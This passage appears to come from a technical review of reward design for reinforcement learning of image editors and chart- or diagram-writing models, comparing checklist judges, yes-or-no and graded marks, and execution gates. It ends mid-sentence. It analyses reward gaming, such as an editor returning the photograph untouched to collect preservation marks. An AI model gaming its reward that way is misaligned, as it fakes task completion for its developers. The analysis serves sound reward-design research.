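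### A small judge trained on yes and no

In *Visual Jev Rewards*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, training it to combine people and objects from several reference photographs in a new scene. ("Jev" is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a set of possible answers.) In this task, an image can get a "yes" on every separate question and still be wrong. Suppose the instruction is for a particular person to hold a particular dog, but the result shows that person holding a different dog, with the right one standing nearby. Three simple questions would all get a "yes", because the person is present, the right dog is present and the person is holding a dog.

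To close the gap, each question includes the identities of the participants, as in "Does the reference person hold the reference dog?". The correct answer is

$$y = C \wedge I_1 \wedge I_2,$$

where $C$ is true if one participant is holding the other, and $I_1$ and $I_2$ are true if they are the person and the dog in the reference photographs. One false part makes the whole answer "no".

GPT-5.4 wrote 1,634 questions for 200 tasks, about eight each, from the instructions and reference photographs alone. The judge is Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run locally. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,477 examples with yes-or-no labels, using the standard loss for two-way classification:

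$$L = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a "yes" answer. The labels are strict, but the reward is the average of this probability over all the questions, so it can take any value from 0 to 1.

Fine-tuning raised the judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no", from 84.1% to 95.2%. But accurate answers to single questions clearly didn't produce accurate rankings of whole pictures. On 126 pairs that people had ranked, the averaged answers matched the human ranking 63.5% of the time, compared with 60.3% for direct grades from a judge with 27 billion parameters. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8 to +17 percentage points. The top-ranked picture had a severe identity error in 47.6% of tasks with the checklist and 45.2% with direct grades. Some tasks offered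 no acceptable picture, which raises both figures.

The two rewards worked almost equally well in training. After 30 GRPO updates, the editor's score rose from 41.8 to 52.5 out of 100 with the checklist and to 51.8 with direct grades. Li and colleagues ran each version once, and GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, drafted the labels and gave the final scores. The result gives little reason to think that yes-or-no questions produce a better editor, but it suggests that they allow a small judge to perform about as well as one nearly seven times its size.

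### Marks that lead back to a score

In *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) present Edit-R1, a method that produces a grade from a checklist. A multimodal model breaks each instruction into about ten "principles", phrased as yes-or-no questions. Three or four ask whether the edit follows the instruction, three or four whether it keeps what should stay the same, and two or three whether the image quality is good. The judge reasons through the questions and marks each 0 or 1, choosing 0 when in doubt.

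It then calculates the average, but doesn't have to use it as the final score. Its instructions call for a score from 0 to 10, with decimals allowed, that also reflects how hard the remaining faults would be to fix and whether anything outside the questions has changed. Only this final score is used as the reward.

In one example, the instruction was to turn a modern garage containing two sports cars into a Chinese-style one. The edit met eight of the ten principles, failing the two about the cars' appearance. The judge went back and forth on whether those two mattered, because the instruction was mainly about style, and gave the edit a 7. A developer can inspect the ten marks, but turning eight passes into a 7 requires the kind of overall judgement that a checklist is supposed to avoid.

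Training the judge took two stages. Guo and colleagues first generated about two million edits and had models write evaluations of them. Another model rechecked the marks, and the researchers kept the most accurate evaluation of each edit as a training example. They then used about 10,000 pairs of edits that people had ranked. For each pair, the judge writes $N$ evaluations of both edits, and an evaluation of the better edit earns

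$$r_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[s_j^{\text{better}} > s_k^{\text{worse}}\big],$$

which is the share of the worse edit's scores that it exceeds. Suppose the better edit gets scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the worse one gets 4, 5, 6 and 7. The evaluation that ended in an 8 beats all four and earns 1, while the one that ended in a 6 beats two and earns 0.5. Training therefore reinforces the reasoning that led to the 8. Evaluations of the worse edit earn rewards in the same way for scoring below the better one. Only the final scores enter the formula, so this stage doesn't directly check the ten marks.

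On the benchmark that Luo and colleagues used for EditScore, the finished judge agreed with experts in 78.2% of pairs, compared with 72.7% for the average of four EditScore runs. But the judge had also trained on far more data, so the questions can't explain the whole difference. A comparison on the researchers' own benchmark better isolates the effect of the questions. The general-purpose model Seed-1.5-VL chose the better edit in 72.2% of pairs when it only reasoned, and in 79.3% when it also verified the principles.

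Training with Edit-R1 as the reward raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score on GEdit-Bench from 5.77 to 6.24. The gain came from better instruction following, while image quality fell slightly, from 7.25 to 7.20. The stronger Qwen-Image-Edit rose only from 7.45 to 7.50.

Of the four methods, only RubricRL uses strict yes-or-no marks all the way to the reward.

| Source | Answer to each question | How the answers combine | Final reward |
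|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Printed 1 or 0 | Average of ten marks | 11 values from 0 to 1 |
| Li and colleagues | Yes-probability | Average | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| *AlphaGRPO* | Yes-probability | Geometric mean of two averages | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Guo and colleagues | Printed 1 or 0 | The judge weighs them up | Score from 0 to 10 |

### The photograph returned untouched

Image editing creates a problem for checklists that generating a picture from text does not. Most of a photograph should stay the same, so an editor can pass many of the questions by doing nothing. The instruction "make the car red and leave the rest alone" might lead to these six questions:

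- Is the bodywork red?
- Does the red paint cover all of the bodywork?
- Is the garage door still grey?
- Is the number plate unchanged?
- Are the wheels and windows unchanged?
- Is the car still in the same position?

An editing model that returns the photograph of the blue car unchanged fails the two questions about the change and passes the other four, so it gets a reward of 0.67. An edit that paints the car properly but tints the door, blurs the plate and darkens the windows passes only three questions and gets 0.50.

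Suppose a rollout group contains the untouched photograph, two of these clumsy edits and one edit whose only fault is a pink door. The average reward is 0.625. GRPO gives the untouched photograph an advantage of +0.30 and each clumsy edit −0.90, so training pushes the policy towards leaving the photograph unchanged and away from clumsy attempts at the edit.

The table compares three repairs. The fourth output is a new picture of a different red car in a different place.

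| Output | Plain average | "Is the bodywork red?" required | Double weight on the change | Product of the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red car, pink door | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Red car, three things damaged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Different picture of a red car | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |

A required criterion sets the reward to zero unless the output meets it. In the group above, this lowers the untouched photograph's advantage from +0.30 to −1.54. But a single wrong answer from the judge can reduce a good edit's reward to zero. If no output in a group meets the criterion, they all get zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

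Weights have a milder effect. Any weight above 1.5 on each of the two questions about the change moves the clumsy edit ahead of the untouched photograph, but with a weight of 2, the untouched photograph still gets half the maximum score.

The product multiplies the share of changes made by the share of things preserved:

$$R = \frac{\text{changes made}}{2} \times \frac{\text{things preserved}}{4}$$

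This gives zero both to an editor that does nothing and to one that replaces the whole picture, but only if the designer multiplies the right two parts. The formula in *AlphaGRPO* multiplies a content score by a quality score and takes the square root. If all six questions counted as content and the photograph had perfect quality, the untouched version would get $\sqrt{4/6 \times 1} = 0.82$.

A checklist can easily become lopsided. In Edit-R1's instructions for writing principles, a sample checklist for converting a picture to anime style has nine questions, only one of which is about the conversion. A good photograph returned unchanged would pass the other eight. To avoid rewarding this, Guo and colleagues tell the judge to give a final score of 0 to any edit that is nearly identical to the original, which works like a required criterion.

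### Objections and replies

A checklist rewards only what its questions cover. If no question mentions the garage door, the policy can turn it pink without losing reward. The usual fix is to add questions. In RubricRL, going from four criteria to ten raised the GenEval score from 0.787 to 0.847, although twelve did slightly worse than ten. In *AlphaGRPO*, BAGEL scored 85.0 on GenEval after training with the full set of questions, but only 81.1 with a limit of ten per prompt, which was below its score before training.

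GenEval isn't a neutral test of coverage, though, because it checks objects, numbers, colours and positions, which these questions also tend to cover, and RubricRL's instructions to o4-mini for choosing criteria mention GenEval by name. There is better evidence from a separate model that rates how attractive pictures look, whose average rating of the Phi3 generator's pictures rose from 4.96 to 5.36 after training on the checklist. The gains therefore weren't confined to the items on the list. Still, *LatentUM* (2026), which describes a model that rewards its own pictures, acknowledges that this reward has so far worked only with questions about composition, and calls for holistic rewards for open-ended pictures.

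Another objection is that a plain average treats a missing car and a blurred number plate as equally serious. Feng and colleagues say their method adapts the weights to each prompt, but it adapts only the list of criteria, and each criterion always counts for a tenth of the reward. Li and colleagues tried averaging within each category of question before averaging across categories, so that a category with many questions wouldn't dominate. Agreement with people rose from 63.5% to 65.1%, or two more pairs out of 126. Choosing weights again requires deciding how much each quality matters, but the designer decides this once and openly, instead of leaving it to the judge for every picture.

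Strict marks also give no credit for small improvements, such as a door that goes from bright pink to faintly pink. To reward these, a designer can add narrower questions or use yes-probabilities. In *AlphaGRPO*, replacing strict marks with yes-probabilities raised the GenEval score from 84.0 to 85.1 and the TIIF-Bench score on long prompts from 78.9 to 79.5, but brought no gain on short prompts. These differences are small, and in *RubricRL* strict marks beat continuous ones.

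The remaining objection is the money and time required. With 16 pictures and ten criteria, RubricRL needs 160 verdicts for every prompt, or about 1.76 million for one pass through its 11,000 training examples. Feng and colleagues put the cost at about $1,180 per pass, or less than a tenth of a cent per verdict. A pass took about 35 hours, compared with 36 for a mixture of several local reward models and 17 for CLIPScore alone.

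A local judge can be more efficient. In *AlphaGRPO*, each extra question adds about 20 tokens of input and one token of output, because the judge processes the picture once and reuses the result. Running a copy of the judge on every training machine cut the wait for rewards from 40.8 seconds to 7.3. Judging one batch of pictures while the policy generates the next then cut the wait to almost nothing, although the amount of judging stayed the same.

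## How code generators combine both

Developers of chart and diagram generators usually combine a yes-or-no check on the program with a graded score for the picture. A computer can check whether the program runs and draws something without needing a judge, but whether the picture is right is a matter of degree. Photo editing has no program to check, so its reward depends entirely on a judge's opinion of the picture.

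Code also lets developers measure much of what a picture contains. A program that draws a chart includes the title, the colours and every number, while a photograph doesn't come with a list of its parts. If the developers have a correct program for the same chart, they can use simple rules to compare the two programs.

### One program from execution to reward

Suppose the policy is given a bar chart of four products and has to write a Python program that reproduces it. Its program runs, but the fourth bar has a height of 17 instead of 15, and the long product names overlap.

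Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the SFT Plateau*, train a model for this task with multimodal structured reinforcement learning (MSRL). ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, or training on finished examples.) Their reward has three parts. One is an execution score, which is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't.

The text score comes from rules that compare the program with the correct one. Data values make up 40% of it, the chart type 30%, and the layout, title and labels 10% each. A value passes if it is within 5% of the correct one, so three of the four bars pass. If everything else matches, the text score is $0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.90$.

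For the visual score, the software renders the chart, and a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares it with the original. The judge gives up to 20 points each for chart type, text, data and style, and up to 10 each for layout and clarity. Suppose it deducts 5 points for the wrong bar and 7 for the overlapping names, which leaves 88 out of 100. In the last stage of training, each part has a weight of one half:

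$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{text}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{visual}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{exec}} = 0.45 + 0.44 + 0.50 = 1.39$$

The maximum reward is 1.5. A program that produces no picture gets a visual score of zero, a rule known as an *execution gate*. In MSRL the gate doesn't apply to the text score, so a program with the right data and one misspelt command can still get 0.50.

The next table puts these two programs in a group with a nearly perfect one. (Real groups in MSRL have eight.)

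| Program | Reward | Advantage in the group of three | Advantage without the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect copy | 1.49 | +0.81 | +1 |
| Wrong bar, overlapping names | 1.39 | +0.60 | −1 |
| Misspelt command, no picture | 0.50 | −1.41 | – |

As long as some programs crash, GRPO reinforces almost any program that runs, including the one that draws the flawed chart. Once the crashes stop, that same program gets a negative advantage. The yes-or-no part of the reward therefore matters most early in training and the graded parts matter most later, even though each part's weight in the reward stays the same.

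### What rules can measure

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records what the program draws as it runs. It does this by replacing functions in Matplotlib, the Python library that draws the charts. Whenever the program puts text on the chart, for example, the replacement function records the words and then passes the command on. *MM-ReCoder* records the correct program the same way and compares the two records on text, colour, chart type and layout. The rule-based reward is the average of the four scores.

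This record shows which words the program drew, but not whether anyone can read them. A model trained on these rules alone produced a chart whose labels overlapped, and the chart received the full score of 1. Tang and colleagues report that the rules can also miss inaccurate data points and badly sized fonts. They therefore add a judge's score, using the same six aspects and 100 points as MSRL. The judge's clarity points depend partly on whether elements overlap.

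Rules can also take account of position. In *ChartEditor*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a model to edit charts through code. The model receives a picture of a chart and an instruction, but not the original program, and writes a program for the edited chart. Their reward doesn't use an AI judge because they found that such judges often hallucinate when they evaluate edited charts.

For each type of object, such as bars or points, the software calculates how similar every drawn object is to every object in the correct chart. For bars it uses the overlap in area, and for points the distance. It then finds the pairing with the highest total similarity and computes

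$$S = \frac{1}{\max(M, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} s_{jk},$$

where $M$ is the number of objects drawn, $N$ is the correct number, and $s_{jk}$ is the similarity of a pair. If the program draws five bars where there should be four, and four of them match exactly, the score is 4/5. A weighted sum over all object types gives the rendering score. The software multiplies it by 1 if the program ran and by 0 if it crashed or took longer than 30 seconds.

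This reward has the same weakness as a checklist that gives an unedited photograph most of the marks. If the instruction is to remove one of ten bars, a program that draws all ten gets 9/10 for the bars. The policy has less incentive to skip the edit here, though, because it can't return its input and still has to write a program that reproduces the chart.

### Grades, questions and lists of differences

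The judges in MSRL and MM-ReCoder print a score out of 100, which the software uses directly. Of the scoring methods compared in *UniWorld-V2*, printed scores agreed least with people's judgements, but the chart judges have an easier task because they can compare each chart with a picture of the correct one. Ma and colleagues also use a yes-or-no verdict, but only to choose training data. GPT-4.1-mini marks each candidate chart 1 or 0 for image quality, and people who checked 100 rejected charts agreed with it in more than 90% of cases.

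In *OmniDiagram*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to write diagrams in LaTeX, Mermaid and PlantUML, and ask separate questions about each picture. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini writes yes-or-no questions for each diagram, ten in the paper's examples. For a flowchart about connecting to a private network, one question is whether an arrow labelled "No" leads from the diamond to a red box. Another is whether the diagram is free of overlapping text and lines.

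During training, Qwen3-VL-32B answers the questions about the rendered diagram. It can give marks such as 0.5 for partly correct elements. The average mark makes up 90% of the reward, and the other 10% depends on whether the output follows the required format. A diagram that fails to render gets an average of zero. This method doesn't need a correct program, which helps when the policy works from a written description that many layouts would satisfy. However, the right answer to every question is "yes", so a judge biased towards "yes" will pass bad diagrams.

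Yang and colleagues defend the intermediate marks with a short proof. If a mark $X$ lies between 0 and 1 and has the mean $\mu$, then

$$\text{Var}(X) \le \mu(1-\mu),$$

and the two sides are equal only if every mark is 0 or 1. With a mean of 0.5, strict marks have a variance of 0.25. If a quarter of the marks are 0, half are 0.5 and a quarter are 1, the variance drops to 0.125. Averaging ten questions lowers it further, to a tenth if the marks are independent but only to 55% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

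The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that intermediate marks train a better model. Variance includes real differences in quality between diagrams, which the policy must learn from, as well as the judge's random errors. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores. The paper doesn't report a training run with strict marks, which would have tested the claim.

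Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-ERM*, train a judge to list what is wrong. They collected pairs of correct and flawed pictures of charts, tables and vector graphics. Strong models introduced some of the flaws on purpose, and others were genuine mistakes by weaker models. GPT-5-mini described each difference by type, location and severity, and Qwen3-VL-8B learned to produce such lists. The reward for a program that renders is

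$$r = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{S}{S_{\max}}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the severities and $S_{\max}$ is the highest sum in the batch for that type of task. Suppose the judge gives the wrong bar a severity of 2 and the overlapping names a severity of 1. If the worst chart in the batch has a total of 12, the reward is 1.75. A program that doesn't render gets 0. The policy can also use the list to revise its program after training, which it couldn't do with only a number.

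### How much a crash should cost

The five systems differ in what they give a program that crashes.

| System | Yes-or-no parts | Graded parts | What does the grading | Most a crash can earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRL | Program runs | Text score and six-aspect score | Rules and Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.5 of 1.5 |
| MM-ReCoder | Format | Rule-based score and six-aspect score | Rules and Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.1 of 1 |
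| ChartEditor | Program runs, format | Match between objects | Rules | 1 of 2 |
| OmniDiagram | Program renders, format | Average of marks for the questions | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.1 of 1 |
| Visual-ERM | Program renders | Total severity of the differences | Trained Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 of 2 |

ChartEditor's figure is less generous than it looks because the full point is for following the format and cancels out in any group where every program does so.

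A more important difference is whether a program earns something just for running. In OmniDiagram, a diagram that renders but fails every question earns no more than a crash, whereas in Visual-ERM even the worst chart in the batch earns 1 point out of 2. Such a bonus encourages the policy to write working programs before its pictures are any good, but it also favours programs that are less likely to crash over more ambitious ones. Suppose a plain chart always runs and earns 0.4 for quality, while an ambitious one would earn 0.9 but crashes 30% of the time. The ambitious chart earns more on average without the bonus (0.63 against 0.40), but a bonus of 1 for running puts the plain chart ahead (1.40 against 1.33).

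A gate also needs a policy that can already write working programs. Before training, the smaller of Yang and colleagues' two models produced a diagram that rendered for 32.6% of written descriptions. If every attempt had that chance of rendering, all four programs in a group would fail 21% of the time. The real share would probably be higher, because failures are likely to cluster on hard diagrams.

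When Yang and colleagues skipped supervised training and went straight to reinforcement learning, their model ended up writing only Mermaid code, even when the instruction asked for another language. Chen and colleagues also had too few working programs at the start. They trained first on single charts with single instructions and gradually introduced harder cases, which raised the share of programs that ran from 73.6% to 76.8%.

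### Removing one part at a time

Removing parts of the reward can test the claim that a yes-or-no gate followed by a grade works best. Two of the papers did this on ChartMimic, a benchmark in which models reproduce charts as code. Its low-level score uses rules to compare text, layout, chart type and colour, and its high-level score is GPT-4o's grade for the picture. Scores aren't directly comparable between the two papers, because the papers report different low-level scores for the same earlier model.

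| Paper | Reward in training | Programs that run | Low-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | None (supervised training only) | 93.2% | 73.0 | 77.6 |
| | Text rules | 97.0% | 78.1 | 82.7 |
| | Judge | 97.4% | 79.1 | 84.0 |
| | Text rules, then both | 97.5% | 79.5 | 83.8 |
| Tang and colleagues | Rules | 95.0% | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| | Rules and judge | 95.0% | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| | Judge | 95.5% | 78.2 | 83.8 |

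In MSRL, the judge alone did as well as the combination, but adding the rules reduced the compute needed. Training with the judge alone took 1,344 GPU hours, compared with 912 for the two-stage combination and 240 for the rules alone. Halving the number of examples in the second stage cut the combination's total to 576 hours and left the high-level score unchanged.

In MM-ReCoder, removing the judge lowered the high-level score by about five points, and removing the rules lowered the low-level score by about six. Both parts therefore appeared necessary, but Tang and colleagues took both rewards from ChartMimic, the benchmark used to measure these drops. Their rules are its low-level score, and their judge grades the same six aspects as its high-level score, using a different model. Training on one of these scores naturally raises that score most. Ma and colleagues wrote their own text rules,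 which may be why removing them hurt performance so little.

In MM-ReCoder, the weight of the judge's score had little effect. A weight of 0.1 gave a high-level score of 83.7, and weights from 0.3 to 0.9 gave scores between 83.7 and 85.3. This is probably because GRPO magnifies small differences in the judge's scores when the rules give every chart in a group the same score.

The quality of the judge mattered more. When a judge with 7 billion parameters replaced the one with 72 billion, the high-level score dropped from 83.7 to 82.6 and the low-level score from 84.3 to 81.0. But running the larger judge took 32 GPUs, in addition to the 128 that Tang and colleagues used to train the policy.

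Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between binary and graded rewards. They trained one model with two yes-or-no rewards, for format and execution, and another with those two plus the graded rendering score. On their own benchmark, the average score was 54.6 with the binary rewards and 58.1 with all three. A model trained with the format reward alone scored 50.8.

The execution reward got more programs to run, but the charts' fidelity scores for text and colour fell by about a point. Adding the rendering score raised the text score from 46.5 to 52.9 and the colour score from 53.7 to 64.1. This supports adding a graded reward to the yes-or-no execution reward, although the graded reward used rules similar to the benchmark's.

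An alternative to using a judge is to measure the similarity between two charts with DINO, a network that converts pictures into lists of numbers. Liu and colleagues show a chart that scores above 0.99 on DINO similarity despite errors in the colour bar, the vertical axis and the positions of the bubbles. Yet training on DINO similarity raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average on ChartMimic from 69.6 to 76.1, while training with their own judge raised it to 78.0. With a different starting model, DINO provided about half of the judge's gain. These results count against their claim that detailed visual feedback is necessary for reinforcement learning on such tasks. Ma and colleagues also got about half of the judge's improvement in the high-level score from DINO.

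In their comparisons, Ma, Tang, Chen, Yang and their colleagues never give a crashing program credit for its picture, which would make little sense with no picture to grade. They also never replace the graded score with a yes-or-no judgement of whether the picture is right. Their results therefore support grading pictures, but can't show that a graded score works better than a yes-or-no judgement from the same judge.

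### More working programs or better pictures?

In most of these benchmarks, a program that crashes scores zero for its image, so a model's average can rise simply because more of its programs run. Tang and colleagues saw this when Qwen3-VL-8B revised its own code. Its low-level score rose by 1.5 points, while the share of programs that ran rose by 10.7 points. For charts that had already rendered on the first attempt, the score fell by about one point on average.

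The same check applies to the gains from training. Assuming that failures count as zero, dividing the average score by the share of programs that ran gives an estimate of the average score of the programs that ran.

| Comparison | Programs that run | Average score | Estimate for working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRL, before and after both rewards | 93.2% → 97.5% | 77.6 → 83.8 | 83 → 86 |
| MM-ReCoder, without and with the judge | 95.0% → 95.0% | 78.6 → 83.7 | 83 → 88 |
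| ChartEditor, format reward only and all rewards | 66.3% → 76.8% | 50.8 → 58.1 | 77 → 76 |
| OmniDiagram, diagrams from pictures | 88.6% → 93.0% | 69.5 → 72.2 | 78 → 78 |
| OmniDiagram, diagrams from descriptions | 86.5% → 90.3% | 64.0 → 70.8 | 74 → 78 |
| Visual-ERM, Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.2% → 92.5% | 72.7 → 84.6 | 88 → 91 |

(The scores for MSRL, MM-ReCoder and Visual-ERM are high-level scores on ChartMimic. Those for OmniDiagram are visual scores for its smaller model.)

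The increase in working programs accounts for essentially all of the gain for ChartEditor, and for OmniDiagram when it copies diagrams from pictures. This estimate is somewhat unfair to the trained models, because the additional programs that run are probably those for the hardest charts, which lower the average. The pictures themselves improved most clearly in MM-ReCoder, where adding the judge raised the high-level score by five points without changing the share of programs that ran.

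## Do the grades between pass and fail carry information?

If a checklist allows a third verdict, "partially satisfied", the judge can give half a mark for a garage door that the edit has tinted a faint pink. Supporters of graded scores think the half mark carries information about the edit, while supporters of yes-or-no verdicts suspect it is mostly noise because judges have no rule for where "partially" begins and ends.

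Almost all the evidence on this point comes from judges of text such as research reports, chat answers and solutions to maths problems, so it applies to pictures only by analogy.

### Why some developers drop the middle grade

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested AI judges on long reports written by three commercial research agents. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks. Human experts and three AI judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The researchers measured how well the marks agreed, then merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" and measured again.

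Sharma and colleagues measure how well the judges match the experts with macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each grade. A grade's F1 score is high if the judge gives that grade where the experts did and nowhere else. The judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with two grades, but only between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell good reports from bad ones.

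The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the same problem in StepFun's training of a research agent. The reward at first gave 1, 0.5 or 0 for each criterion. Agreement was lower on "partially satisfied" than on the other grades, both among strong judge models and between those models and human experts. StepFun therefore removed the middle grade by counting a partly present desirable feature as missing and a partly present fault as a full fault. The company expects this to give a steadier reward and faster training, but the report's account of the reward includes no agreement figures and no comparison with a policy trained on all three grades.

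People can find middle grades hard to use too. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) states that the language model's developers used yes-or-no marks for some criteria because even experts struggled to apply five levels accurately.

Better definitions may improve agreement. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, agreement on three grades rose by about 0.03, slightly more than agreement on two grades did. A middle grade can also have an exact meaning. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges with a program that checks whether a model called software tools correctly. The program gives half a mark for a call's structure if the call includes every required argument plus some unnecessary ones.

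### Why agreement falls when there are more grades

Part of the drop in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* is arithmetic. In the invented example below, a person and a judge each mark the same 100 criteria.

| Person's mark | Judge: not satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: fully | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not satisfied | 20 | 7 | 5 | 32 |
| Partially | 7 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Fully | 5 | 8 | 35 | 48 |
| Total | 32 | 20 | 48 | 100 |

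The person and the judge agree on 60 criteria (20 + 5 + 35). If "partially" is counted as "not satisfied", they also agree on the 14 criteria that one marked "not" and the other "partially", which raises the total to 74. Macro F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.74, roughly the gap that Sharma and colleagues found, although neither the person nor the judge has regraded any criteria.

Sharma and colleagues obtained their two-level figures in the same way, without asking the judges a new yes-or-no question, so their comparison can't show that judges answer such questions more reliably. A shorter scale also raises the score expected by chance. A judge that assigned grades at random, using each as often as the experts did, would get a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three.

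Their figures allow a rough test of whether the middle grade is pure noise. Suppose the judges chose between "fully" and "not fully" as before, then split the failures between "not" and "partially" at random, in the experts' proportions. The F1 scores of the two failing grades would add up to the F1 score of the merged grade, but macro F1 would average over three grades instead of two. It would therefore drop to two-thirds of its two-level value, from an average of 0.73 to 0.49. The actual three-grade average was 0.55, and every combination of judge and research agent kept more than two-thirds of its two-level score. If the judges used the grades about as often as the experts did, they could tell partial from complete failures slightly better than chance.

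*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measure of agreement matters. The benchmark tests whether chatbots misuse stored facts about a user, and a judge scores the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. A human annotator scored 102 of the same responses, in two sets. The annotator and the judge gave exactly the same score in 54% of cases, but in 78% to 79% they agreed on whether the score was at least 3, the benchmark's threshold for failure.

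Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was however higher with all five grades than with pass or fail. It was 0.63 rather than 0.57 in one set and 0.73 rather than 0.54 in the other. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the five-grade version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But the judge's score was within one point of the annotator's in 88% of cases in one set and 84% in the other, so most of the disagreements that lowered exact agreement were small.

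### Agreement with people and usefulness for ranking

A reward needs to tend to give better outputs higher marks, but it doesn't have to match people's marks exactly. With GRPO, a judge that scored every edit one point too low would produce the same advantages as a perfect one.

In the table above, the judge's "partially" grade is a good guide to the person's average mark, even though the person gave the same grade on only 5 of the 20 criteria that the judge marked "partially". If the person's marks are scored as 0, 0.5 and 1, they average 0.27 on the criteria that the judge marked "not satisfied", 0.53 on those it marked "partially" and 0.81 on those it marked "fully". Merging "partially" with "not satisfied" gives both groups a reward of zero, which discards the difference between 0.27 and 0.53.

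Sharma and colleagues found that the three research agents ranked in the same order with three grades (overall scores of 0.677, 0.664 and 0.566) as with two (0.615, 0.597 and 0.487). However, each score is an average over 101 tasks, so many errors cancel out. In training, the reward has to separate a handful of outputs for a single task, where a middle grade would be most useful.

Verma and colleagues found that dropping the middle grade changed a ranking of six judges almost completely. They ranked the judges by how well their marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 matched the checking program, then counted every 0.5 as correct and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.03. They take this as evidence that the middle grade isn't random noise. But counting every 0.5 as correct favours judges that give the middle grade often, and six judges are too few for a reliable correlation.

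### How many grades are best?

If middle grades are worth having, the next decision is how many to use. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks and included summaries, chat answers and possibly toxic statements. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation (ICC), which equals 1 if the two sets of scores are identical.

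| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

This favours the 0-to-5 scale but doesn't show that six levels are better than eleven, because raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.5 out of 5, on every scale. The experiment therefore compares the scales' endpoints more than their number of levels. If fewer levels were better, the 0-to-100 scale should have done worst, but it came a close second. The experiment also had no yes-or-no condition.

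Agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale for chat answers but on the 0-to-100 scale for judging whether two sentences mean the same, although each benchmark supplied only 25 items. Changing the scale barely affected the models' own scores for toxicity (average ICC of 0.95 between scales), but it affected their scores for chat answers more (0.74). Part of a grade for open-ended work evidently depends on the scale rather than on the output.

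The ICC is also stricter than training requires, because it drops when a judge is consistently harsh or lenient. For summaries, the ICC never exceeded 0.58, but the models' scores correlated fairly well with people's, so judges like these could still rank summaries usefully.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues also chose a five-point scale, after trying scales from 5 to 10 points on 30 samples. Five was the coarsest scale they tried, so the result doesn't show how two or three grades would compare. They based the choice on how well three judge models agreed with one another, which is a risky criterion. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the scoring instructions made judges agree more with one another but not with people. *PersistBench* uses its five grades mainly to decide whether each response passes or fails.

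Smaller comparisons don't point to one best number of grades either. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), one judge's rank correlation was −0.07 on a three-point scale, 0.22 on a five-point scale and 0.01 on a seven-point scale. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that adding levels generally helped coarse scoring methods but harmed fine ones.

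### What a pass-or-fail verdict hides

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, makes a mathematical case for a third grade. The paper treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score $S$ with a fixed cutoff $\tau$. The output passes if its score is above the cutoff. Now suppose training stretches the scores around the cutoff by a factor $d$:

$$S' = \tau + d\,(S - \tau)$$

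With $d = 1.5$ and a cutoff of 7, a score of 8 rises to 8.5 and a score of 5 falls to 4. Every score stays on the same side of the cutoff, so no verdict changes.

Take a policy whose edits have hidden scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The cutoff is half a standard deviation above the mean, so 31% of the edits pass. After the stretch, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 3. The cutoff is again half a standard deviation above the mean, and 31% still pass, although the average edit has become worse. A second cutoff at 4, which separates partial from complete failures, exposes the change:

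| | Not satisfied (below 4) | Partially (4 to 7) | Fully (above 7) | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stretch | 16% | 53% | 31% | 0.57 |
| After the stretch | 31% | 38% | 31% | 0.50 |

The theorem extends this to several criteria at once. Suppose the hidden scores follow a joint bell curve with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. A changed policy, marked with a dagger, produces exactly the same distribution of pass-or-fail verdicts if and only if

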